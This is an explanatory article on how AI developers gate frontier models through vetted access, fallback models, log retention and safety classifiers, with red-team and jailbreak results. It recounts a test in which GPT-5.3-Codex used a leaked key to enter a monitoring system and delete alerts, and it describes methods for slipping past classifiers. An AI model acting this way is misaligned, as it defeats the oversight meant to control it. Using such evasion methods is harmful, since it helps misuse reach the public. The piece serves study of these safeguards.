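# Restricted access, fallback models and log retention in the release of frontier AI models

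## The three controls and the problem they address

Restricted access, fallback models and log retention are three controls that AI developers place on the release of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Under restricted access, the developer gives the least guarded version of a model only to people or organisations it has vetted. A fallback model is a weaker model that answers when an automated check stops the main one from answering. Log retention, or data retention, means storing prompts and outputs for a set time so that the developer can look for misuse in them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, both released their most capable models under controls of this kind in 2026.

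Because of the controls, Anthropic released one underlying model in June 2026 as two products at the same price. Claude Fable 5 is open to everyone, while Claude Mythos 5 is open to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers and has some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also reported that the two share a model. This arrangement is unusual for software, where companies often sell a cheap edition with fewer features and an expensive one with more. Fable 5 has nearly all the features and loses them only on a few subjects, chiefly cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.

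### Dual-use requests

Those subjects differ from others because the same request can serve defence or research in some hands and attack in others. Such requests are usually called dual-use. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code". A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do what its owner did not intend. The owner wants a list of such flaws to repair them, and an attacker who has obtained the code wants the same list to break in. The wording doesn't show which of them is asking, because an attacker can also write "my code".

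Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic tested how well its models could predict the effect of a genetic change on the outer shell of an adeno-associated virus, a small virus that gene therapies use as a carrier. The models outperformed protein models built mainly for this kind of work. A therapy company would pay for that skill, but Anthropic worries that it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

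A developer that treats all users alike must either answer requests that could be misused or refuse them. Answering gives attackers "uplift", meaning help they could not have found elsewhere, for instance through a search engine, while refusing denies help to people who repair software and develop drugs. OpenAI concedes that restrictions meant to prevent harm have in the past hindered good-faith work. It also argues that defenders should have the tools first, because other providers will soon offer models with similar skills, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This argument is reasonable, though it also serves OpenAI's commercial interests, and its strength depends on how soon rival models arrive. Refusing would hinder attackers considerably if those models were years away, but would mostly hinder defenders if they were weeks away.

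The developer sells the model in two versions to try to avoid the choice. The developer cannot tell the purpose of a request from its text alone, so it looks for information outside the text.

### Who is asking, what they ask, and what the requests add up to

A restricted-access programme gives vetted people or organisations a model, or a less restricted version of it, that others cannot use. Anthropic (2026) explains the reasoning in a plan from October 2024 that is still on the page for its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic would judge a partner on its general trustworthiness and the benefit of what it wants to do, and this vetting would be a "compensating control" that makes up for the safeguard the company loosens. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its equivalent rulebook, lists identity checks, existing customer relationships,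 limits on the rate of use and a gradual widening of the user group. These measures all support the claim that the people who get access will not use the model to cause severe harm, which a stolen account or a dishonest employee could make false.

Anthropic describes its safety classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems that detect when a user asks the main model for a safeguarded task or when the main model produces a harmful output. In the October 2024 design, an output classifier would update its score as each fragment of the answer appeared, without waiting for the full answer. The classifiers also check files, web search results and stored memory. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* warns that content users never typed can therefore trigger a block.

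When a classifier flags a request, the developer can stop the answer or pass the request to a weaker fallback model. The fallback can still answer harmless questions usefully but lacks the skill that made the main model dangerous, provided it is much weaker than the main model on the subject concerned. Classifiers also flag some harmless requests, which are called false positives. These are bound to be common on dual-use subjects, where harmless and harmful requests look alike.

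Some misuse can't be detected from a single request, however good the classifier. The clearest example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one will get past the model's safeguards. Each failed attempt may look like a clumsy question, so the attack can be recognized only from the series. The same page adds espionage and data-extortion campaigns, which also can be detected only across many requests.

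A developer can examine a series of requests only if it has stored them. Retention is therefore paired with monitoring, in which automated systems scan the stored traffic and pass on suspicious cases for further review. In 2024, Anthropic planned to have a cheap model scan everything and a stronger one examine whatever looked suspicious. This process is too slow to run while a user waits, but it is practical afterwards.

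This conflicts with zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement under which the developer does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after processing. ZDR is the best-known exception to Anthropic's ordinary rule for programmers who use its models through the API, the interface that lets other software send requests. *How long do you store my organization's data?* says that the company deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, unless the two sides agree otherwise or it must keep them longer to enforce its usage policy or obey the law. Some business customers value ZDR because they handle confidential material. But a developer that doesn't store prompts and outputs can't compare them later, and in June 2026 Anthropic made 30-day retention a default condition for using its strongest models.

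The three questions overlap in practice. Anthropic says it is using signals of how far it can trust an account in the classifiers on its Opus models, the tier below Mythos and Fable. A check on what the models are used for therefore also takes into account who is using them.

### Refusal training and account bans

Refusal training and classifier-based monitors are two older, related safeguards. In refusal training, the developer trains the model itself to decline certain requests. OpenAI says its GPT-5.3-Codex model learned to refuse requests such as stealing credentials, and mentions classifier-based monitors as a separate measure.

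Refusal training changes the model itself, so the tendency to refuse is present wherever the model is used. Removing that tendency can require another model. For example, OpenAI's framework calls for measuring a model's full capability on a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and notes that this may need a separate variant. A classifier is separate from the model, so the developer can switch it off for one customer and leave it on for another, or retrain it overnight against a new jailbreak, without changing the model. This makes it easy to offer one model in two versions. Refusal training works best on plainly malicious requests. On dual-use requests, the model lacks the same information that everyone else does.

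A developer bans an account only after finding a breach of its rules. By then the user has whatever the model has already written, and may come back under another name. OpenAI's framework therefore lists identity checks that stop banned users from opening new accounts at scale. It also suggests testing this by counting how many accounts red-teamers, people whose job is to attack the system, can create before anyone notices.

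OpenAI's framework groups these measures differently. It puts refusal training under "robustness", vetting under "trust-based access", and both automatic blocking and bans under "usage monitoring". Separating blocking from bans still seems useful, because a classifier acts on one request within seconds, whereas a ban has to wait for evidence, which is often in the logs.

### One request, three users

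Suppose an engineer at a small payments company uploads the company's code and asks a model to find the vulnerabilities in it and write a working exploit for each. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw. Security testers write exploits to confirm that a flaw is real, and attackers write the same ones to break in. Under Anthropic's rules of autumn 2026, how the request is handled depends on who the engineer is.

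In the first case, an engineer with an ordinary account, whom Anthropic has not vetted, sends the request to Fable 5. The request is not plainly malicious, so the model may well answer it despite its refusal training, but the classifiers are more likely to catch it. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 can help with routine security tasks, but users should expect high fallback rates, and building exploits is among the things the safeguards target. If a classifier fires in the Claude app, the system reruns the request on Claude Opus 4.8, tells the engineer about the switch and labels the answer with that model's name. The conversation then stays on Opus. If the engineer switches back to Fable 5, the old request is still in the conversation and may trigger the same check again.

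If Opus's own classifiers also block the request, the engineer can reword it or apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which eases the Opus safeguards for legitimate defensive work. On the API, a blocked request switches to a weaker model only if the customer has set this up. Otherwise, the software receives a reply with a code for why the model stopped. In all these cases, the prompt and any output stay on file for at least 30 days, and a hundred reworded attempts would stand out in those records.

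If the company were a vetted defender with access to Mythos 5, the most capable model would do the whole job, including the exploits, because Anthropic has lifted the cyber safeguards. The clearance is limited by subject. When Anthropic announced the two models, it planned a separate programme for biologists that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber safeguards. The company's use would still be logged, because the retention rule also covers Mythos 5. Vetting does not change what the rules forbid either, so the engineer would still not be allowed to point the model at a competitor's server. In OpenAI's comparable programme, trusted users still may not copy out other people's data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests.

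If the company has zero data retention (ZDR), the request by default never reaches Fable 5. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that ZDR is unavailable wherever customers can use a Covered Model, which is Anthropic's label for a model whose capabilities bring extra rules. The company can turn retention on for one workspace and keep ZDR in the others, or it can run the scan on an older Claude model under its existing terms. By November 2026, a temporary exception also let eligible customers use the Fable models with ZDR for their own internal business applications. Under that exception, the engineer's request would pass through the same classifiers as the unvetted user's, with the same chance of being blocked. If a thief took over the account and sent 300 versions of one prompt, the classifiers would still check each one, but Anthropic would have no stored record of them to compare.

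### When a model is capable enough to need them

Developers do not apply all of this to every model. They publish capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do before it needs extra safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two levels, both tied to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI describes High capabilities as ones that could amplify existing pathways to such harm, and Critical capabilities as ones that could open new pathways. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it automates the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations. It is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. In biology and chemistry, High means meaningful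 help for a novice in making a known threat, and Critical includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards against misuse before OpenAI releases it. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development, and under the 2025 text OpenAI must halt development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* records that GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, was the first model the company placed at the Critical level. The definitions may change. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

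Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover only chemical and biological weapons. As quoted in the online notes *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and deploy weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons. Since a revision in May 2026, it has required that a model be able to stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of such a weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The Covered Model label, which brings the retention rule, is broader and vaguer. It applies to a "substantial step up" over earlier models in fields such as software engineering or cybersecurity, where this creates elevated risk.

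Companies apply the thresholds less mechanically than the definitions suggest. gentic.news points out that Anthropic judged Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to have met CB-1 but not CB-2, yet added protections in response to both thresholds. OpenAI said before its 2026 releases that it was planning as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity. Tests of dangerous capability leave a good deal of doubt, and both companies have been willing to add safeguards before resolving it. An outsider therefore cannot tell from the definitions alone which controls a given model will have.

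## 2019 to January 2026: staged release and the first real-time classifiers

Restricted access is the oldest of the three controls. OpenAI tried an early form of it in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that continued whatever text a user gave it. The company released the model in four sizes over nine months, from smallest to largest, an approach known as staged release. The smallest version, released in February, had 124 million parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters followed in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model followed in November.

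OpenAI's own report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), says it staged the release because a model flexible enough to help with prose and programming could also help people do harm. The gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Stanford's *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says the aim was to give OpenAI time to test the model and society time to get used to it. The plan seems to have been partly improvised. MIT Technology Review reported in August 2019 that OpenAI had at first withheld the full code, and had moved to a staged release in May. Some researchers thought the caution was sensible, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt.

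OpenAI used the gaps between releases for research with outsiders. By August, four research institutions were studying the full model before its release. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small final increase as a reason to release the full model. A centre at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own texts) to produce propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's output, but judged it too inaccurate to rely on alone.

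In November, OpenAI concluded that it had so far seen "no strong evidence" of misuse. It had found discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases. We can infer little from this about whether staging worked. Perhaps few people wanted to misuse GPT-2, and OpenAI conceded that it could not know of every threat.

Staged release also depended on other developers holding back their models. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, decided not to release the large version, and the developers of Grover, a similar model, withheld their larger versions. By November, other developers had released larger models. OpenAI still finished its staged release, mainly to give the field one complete example.

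The Stanford report raised a different problem. The developer chooses who gets early access, so outside testers may fear losing it if they publish unflattering results. The report therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers.

### Access without the weights

In November 2019 OpenAI gave up control of GPT-2 by publishing its weights, the file of its parameters. A user with the weights can retrain the model, as the Middlebury researchers did. The developer can't see what users do with the weights, and can't recall them. Restricted access, fallback models and log retention all require requests to pass through the developer's computers, so none of them would work on a model released this way.

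*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) described the alternative, in which people use an AI system without possessing it. The developer has to limit what they can do with the system and prevent them from getting round the limits by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Shevlane argued that this works best through cloud services, where the software never reaches the user's machine. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest models this way, through apps and APIs.

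Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed such arrangements on a scale of six options: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website, access through an API, downloadable weights and fully open. More closed options make misuse easier to control but concentrate power in the developer. A system can also become more open sooner than its developer planned. Solaiman reports that in 2022 Stability AI began with hosted access to its image generator, Stable Diffusion, and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

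An API gives the developer a place to check requests but doesn't provide the check itself. A check that reads every request has to be fast, cheap to run and hard to fool.

### How a real-time classifier works

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presented Anthropic's design in January 2025. The design was meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. A universal jailbreak in effect turns the model into one without safeguards. A jailbreak that works only occasionally is of limited use to a novice trying to make a chemical weapon, because the process has many steps and the novice needs detailed, correct answers on nearly all of them but can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

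The "constitution" in the name is a list of allowed and forbidden content, written in ordinary language. The version for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry and listing common medicines, but forbids acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. The list has to include allowed content because a classifier that learns only from forbidden content tends to block harmless questions on the same subject.

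The training examples are synthetic. Anthropic's researchers used a "helpful-only" model, which had not been trained to refuse, to write questions for every part of the list and then harmful and harmless answers to them. They translated and paraphrased these examples and wrapped some of them in known jailbreaks, so that the classifier would recognize the same content in other forms. They also used a model to invent new attacks, and added a pool of harmless text from contractors. If a new danger comes up, the developer can edit the list and generate a new training set.

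The finished system uses two language models as classifiers, one for the prompt and one for the output. The input classifier blocks forbidden questions. It also blocks prompts that try to set up a code for the model's answers, because an encoded answer might get past the output classifier.

The output classifier has a harder job, because it works while the model is still writing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates how likely it is that the *complete* answer will be harmful. In training, the researchers minimized this quantity:

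loss = λ × (next-token error) + Σ error(y, pₖ)

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₖ is the classifier's estimate after k tokens. The sum runs over every token, so the loss is lower when the classifier recognizes a harmful answer early. The first term, with weight λ, preserves its ability to predict ordinary text.

In use, the system permanently stops the answer once the score passes a threshold. To match this, the researchers gradually replaced pₖ during training with the highest score reached so far. A false alarm near the start of a harmless answer then also counts as an error at every later token. The developer chooses the threshold, and a lower one stops more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

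### The 2025 results

Anthropic tested two versions of the system, and some of the best-known figures come from one and some from the other. The prototype was very strict. Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs paid searches for security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They had to get answers to ten questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report. Sharma and colleagues estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417.

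An answer counted as a success if it had at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions, though nine succeeded on more than six. When the researchers required full detail, no report succeeded on more than five. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a programming error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Many of the highest-scoring reports reworded questions until they were nearly harmless, or drew out very long answers that happened to match the marking scheme. This suggests that the classifiers were somewhat stronger than the scores indicate.

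The prototype would also have been unusable, since it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. The improved version used smaller classifiers that needed less compute, and it covered only chemical weapons. Automated jailbreaks, including kinds absent from its training, succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% with the classifiers in place, but the human attackers had not worked on this version. The refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and the compute needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. A version that applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic.

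They also replayed a sample of the attackers' prompts against different combinations of safeguards. About 16% succeeded against a helpful-only model and 14% against a model with ordinary refusal training, so refusal training contributed very little, at least on these prompts. Adding the input classifier cut the success rate to 2%, and adding both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

### The first deployment, in May 2025

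Claude Opus 4 was the first publicly released model on which Anthropic used the classifiers. Crouse (2025), in *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, dates the announcement to 22 May. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need them, but could not rule it out and wanted practice before the question became urgent. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons.

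Parts of the 2026 arrangement already existed. Anthropic could exempt customers it had vetted from some of the blocking, and it kept the right to switch the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse. Slower, more accurate monitors checked traffic afterwards, as far as retention and privacy rules allowed. There was no fallback model, so a blocked request got no answer.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains less reassuring evidence than the January paper. Anthropic had opened a public challenge with eight questions on chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four went on to complete all eight, taking at least 33 hours each and 50 on average. Universal jailbreaks therefore existed, and a skilled person could find one in about a working week, though the answers they produced were usually less detailed than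 those of an unguarded model. The challenge tested earlier classifiers than the ones deployed with Opus 4. Anthropic warned that the deployed ones might be easier to beat because they were smaller and designed to produce fewer false positives.

Anthropic expected some jailbreaks to succeed, so it relied partly on fixing them quickly. It would have a model write many variations on a newly reported attack and retrain the classifier on them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from red-teamers, the researchers trained the classifier on variations of the earlier half, and the attack success rate on the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. Anthropic expected that an effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.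 It published no measurements to support this forecast at the time.

The repair raised false positives on a set of graduate-level biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Before release, on a test of practical virology whose makers had left out some clearly hazardous information, the classifiers blocked 72.3% of the questions or the model's answers to them. Anthropic presented this as evidence of good coverage, but a virologist could just as well read it as a sign of how much of their ordinary work the system would obstruct.

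### Rare misuse and common false alarms

A refusal rate well below 1% is negligible for most users. But misuse is much rarer than that, which limits what a developer can reasonably do in response to a flag. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

Suppose users send 10 million requests and one in 100,000 is harmful. There are then 100 harmful requests. A classifier that catches 99% of them finds 99. If it also flags 0.5% of the 9,999,900 harmless requests, that adds about 50,000 more. In total it flags about 50,100 requests, of which 99 are harmful:

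99 / 50,100 ≈ 0.2%, or about one in 500

The rate of 0.5% is plausible, because Sharma and colleagues set it as the maximum increase in false positives for their improved system on one collection of everyday conversations.

By most standards this is an excellent classifier, since it misses only one harmful request in 100. But nearly all its flags are wrong, because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If each request came from a different person, banning everyone flagged would shut out about 50,000 innocent people to stop 99. Having staff read every flagged request first, at five minutes each, would take more than 4,000 hours.

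Even with a more accurate classifier, most flags would be false. If the classifier in the example wrongly flagged 0.05% of harmless requests, it would produce about 5,000 false flags, and roughly one flag in 50 would be right. At 0.01%, it would still produce about 1,000 false flags alongside the 99 true ones. OpenAI ran into a similar problem with GPT-2 in 2019, when it estimated that a usable detector of machine-written text would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

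A flag of this quality can still justify a mild response. If the system refuses one request, a harmless user loses one answer. If it passes the request to another model, the user may lose very little. But an attacker doesn't lose much either, and can try again a minute later.

This is a reason to look at an account's whole record before banning anyone, since repeated flags are better evidence than a single one. But simply counting flags would be unfair, because some users set off more false alarms than others. Someone who works on viruses, for example, will set off a biology classifier week after week. Whoever decides on the ban therefore has to look at what the person asked.

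### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

OpenAI used a mild response of this kind in 2025 for a problem unrelated to weapons. On 2 September, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would route some sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. According to the passage Reece (2025) quotes, if a conversation showed signs of acute distress, for example, ChatGPT would switch to a model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the user had picked.

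By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the system. After strong reactions from users of the older GPT-4o model, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He said that switching happened message by message and was temporary, and that ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked. The Decoder noted that the scope had since grown from acute distress to any sensitive or emotional topic, and that users would not normally notice a switch unless they asked.

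OpenAI chose the second model because it expected more careful answers from it. By contrast, the fallback that Anthropic introduced with Fable 5 in June 2026 uses a second model because it can do less. A ChatGPT user whom the system wrongly judged to be distressed might get a slower or stiffer reply, but from a model at least as capable. This makes a broad trigger easier to defend than it is with Anthropic's fallback, though the switch may still be unwelcome to someone who deliberately chose another model and wasn't told.

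OpenAI also updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October to respond better to users in distress, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65–80%. If OpenAI's own figure is roughly right, the update also made the router's mistakes less serious, because a distressed user whom the system missed would get a better answer than before. A developer can't do the same for weapons questions, because the danger there comes from the main model's ability to answer them well.

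### A cheap check followed by a costly one

Anthropic built its next system around the mildest response to a flag, which is to check again. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a long harmless text and have the model reassemble it. They could also get the model to answer in disguised language, which an output classifier could miss because it had not seen the prompt. Such attacks tend to make the model less capable. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack of this general type and to 32.3% under another. The difference between the two worried the researchers, who thought attackers would probably find versions that reduced accuracy less.

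Their remedy was an "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computing than the older pair. To save money, they put a cheaper classifier in front of it to pick out suspicious exchanges, much as Anthropic had planned in 2024 for its stored traffic. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first step because each leads only to a second check, which the user never notices.

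In the final version, the first check is a linear probe, which reuses the language model's own computation. The model computes thousands of internal numbers for each token as it writes, and the probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harm. The researchers estimate that, for a mid-sized open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with some 8 billion for a small separate classifier. During training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that one alarming word in a harmless sentence would not trigger it.

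If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines the exchange. The system then combines the two results, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Keeping the probe's result improves accuracy because the two tend to make different mistakes.

Anthropic ran this system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second check, and the full system would have refused 0.05%.

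Red-teamers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts on it. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least half of the unguarded model's detail on more than five of eight weapons questions. The attackers found one such vulnerability, after 30 hours, and none that worked on all eight. The researchers compared four systems:

| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
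|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is the most convincing result. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from January 2025, which makes the improvement look larger than it is, because the older type of system refused only 0.073% in their own comparison. Both intermediate designs also refused less than the final one. On its own, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

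The evidence on security is encouraging but limited. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four serious vulnerabilities, so finding only one could be partly luck. Experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks against the version with two classifiers in sequence, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools. The tests also covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most users never ask anything close to the forbidden questions in those areas, but cybersecurity defenders make suspicious-looking requests every day.

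## February to May 2026: vetted access for cybersecurity work

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, and opened a restricted-access programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model the company classed as High in cybersecurity and the first it had directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities. Paying ChatGPT users could run it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI held back API access because it was still working out how to provide it safely.

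Before the programme, OpenAI had begun a small, invitation-only pilot with its previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, that offered vetted security professionals more permissive models. In February, OpenAI let anyone who did security work apply to the programme and set aside $10 million in API credits for defenders.

### A precautionary High rating

OpenAI had not established that GPT-5.3-Codex was as dangerous as the High level describes. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company reviewed past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had needed three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to scale up or avoid discovery. OpenAI chose a test for each skill. If a model passed all three, the company could no longer rule out that it had reached the High level.

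OpenAI tested the models' ability to find exploits using professional "capture the flag" contests, in which the player breaks into a program to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as GPT-5.2-Codex. To measure consistency, OpenAI had the models attack web applications with real flaws, without seeing the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex. This small gain seems to have mattered because GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short on consistency.

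The clearest improvement came on simulated networks, where the model had to plan an attack and chain several exploits together. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, up from eight for GPT-5.2-Codex. A scenario counted as completed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 tries. In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms and the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key accidentally left in a log file, used it to enter the monitoring system, deleted the alerts and completed the task. OpenAI had not intended this route and closed it, so the scenario counts as one of the three failures.

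These networks lacked the defences and clutter of a well-protected real one, and OpenAI says that passing all three tests is necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Irregular, a security company that tested the model independently, also set it challenges that involved planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks under more realistic constraints. The model solved none of them. The commentator Zvi still praised OpenAI's decision in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, on the principle that a developer who can't show that a model is below a threshold should treat it as above.

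### What unverified users could do

Under Trusted Access, OpenAI made the model's cyber capabilities available by default to every logged-in user, not only verified ones, and monitored how people used them.

OpenAI divided cybersecurity requests into categories and trained the model to respond differently to each. The model was to fully answer low-risk dual-use requests, which are legitimate or educational but could plausibly support an attack. It was to leave the most dangerous details out of its answers to high-risk dual-use requests, which involve work such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning but no actual damage. It was to refuse harmful actions, such as stealing credentials, copying out data or running malware on someone else's systems.

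Users who often made high-risk requests had to verify their identity to keep the advanced capabilities. Most programmers would therefore never have to identify themselves, but an attacker with a new account could use the model until the monitoring system detected a pattern of such requests.

That system had two stages, much like the one Anthropic had been testing for weapons questions. A fast classifier checked whether an exchange was about cybersecurity, and OpenAI set it to catch at least 90% of that content. A slower reasoning model then sorted the exchange into a category. OpenAI tested this second model on deliberately difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version. It caught 77.8% of the risky prompts and 88.8% of the risky answers, but only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers it flagged were actually risky.

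On these examples, about three in five flagged prompts and three in four flagged answers were false positives. OpenAI deliberately accepted this to miss fewer dangerous exchanges. The figures don't give the error rate on ordinary traffic, where harmless requests are far more common but also far easier to classify. They suggest, however, that the system could not reliably distinguish the two kinds of dual-use request, which together cover most of a security professional's work.

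### Getting past the monitor

OpenAI also paid red-teamers to attack the reasoning monitor, with earlier models used in place of GPT-5.3-Codex. One group spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks that would work on six test requests. Six of its 21 submissions worked on all six requests, and another 14 worked on at least four. A second group spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful content that the monitor would wrongly let through, and experts confirmed 132 cases.

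The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. The jailbreak was a single message and scored 77.8% on a set of forbidden cyber requests when the testers allowed up to 200 tries at each.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It argued that such jailbreaks are hard to discover and that people who use them can still be detected afterwards. The second argument is fairly strong against the institute's attack, because 200 tries at one request leave a conspicuous record. But OpenAI concedes that false positives could delay detection by hiding real attackers among harmless users. It also considers one risk under-studied, which is that an attacker could avoid triggering a block by splitting a campaign into many small tasks that each fall into the low-risk category.

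Zvi was less forgiving, arguing that if red-teamers found six complete jailbreaks, many more must exist, and that a developer unable to stop one fixed message is far from stopping attackers who adapt. He thought OpenAI was relying on inconvenience and on the unwillingness of highly skilled people to help attackers, which he said had worked so far.

### Rerouting to GPT-5.2

When the monitor judged a Codex request to be high-risk, OpenAI could send it to GPT-5.2, an older model that OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes as less cyber-capable. *Cyber Safety* says OpenAI expected rerouting to affect a very small portion of traffic, but gives no figure. OpenAI was using a fallback model in cybersecurity four months before Anthropic did so with Fable 5.

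The evidence that GPT-5.2 was much weaker is mixed. On OpenAI's simulated networks, the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 completed seven of the 11 scenarios for which the company reports a result, and GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten of the same 11. Irregular's tests point the other way:

| Irregular's challenges | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 86% | 100% |
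| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | 72% | 80% |
| Evading detection | 53% | 53% |

Irregular ran the two models in different software, so these scores don't prove that GPT-5.2 was better. But they raise the possibility that the fallback was almost as useful to an attacker for some tasks. In that case, rerouting would have annoyed legitimate users while doing little to stop attackers.

The checks caused considerable annoyance because they initially applied mostly to accounts. If OpenAI flagged a programmer's account, the programmer could lose access to GPT-5.3-Codex even for unrelated work, but could regain it by joining Trusted Access. OpenAI acknowledged that the programme would not suit everyone and planned, in most cases, to check individual requests instead of accounts.

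Many users also didn't know that their requests had been rerouted. At first, only a test version of Codex's command-line tool displayed a notice when a request was rerouted, though OpenAI promised notices elsewhere within days. Until then, other users had to check their logs for the model's name. In *Ask HN* (2026), a discussion on the forum Hacker News, a subscriber wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different on 12 February. The logs showed that GPT-5.2 was answering. A later commenter complained that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity.

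Some commenters attributed part of the rerouting to a bug that they believed OpenAI had since fixed. In its documentation, OpenAI mentions no bug and says only that its systems may occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. One poster in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex* accused the company of using "false triggers" to take back access so that people would have to identify themselves. There is no good evidence for that motive, and OpenAI said it wanted very few users to need the programme.

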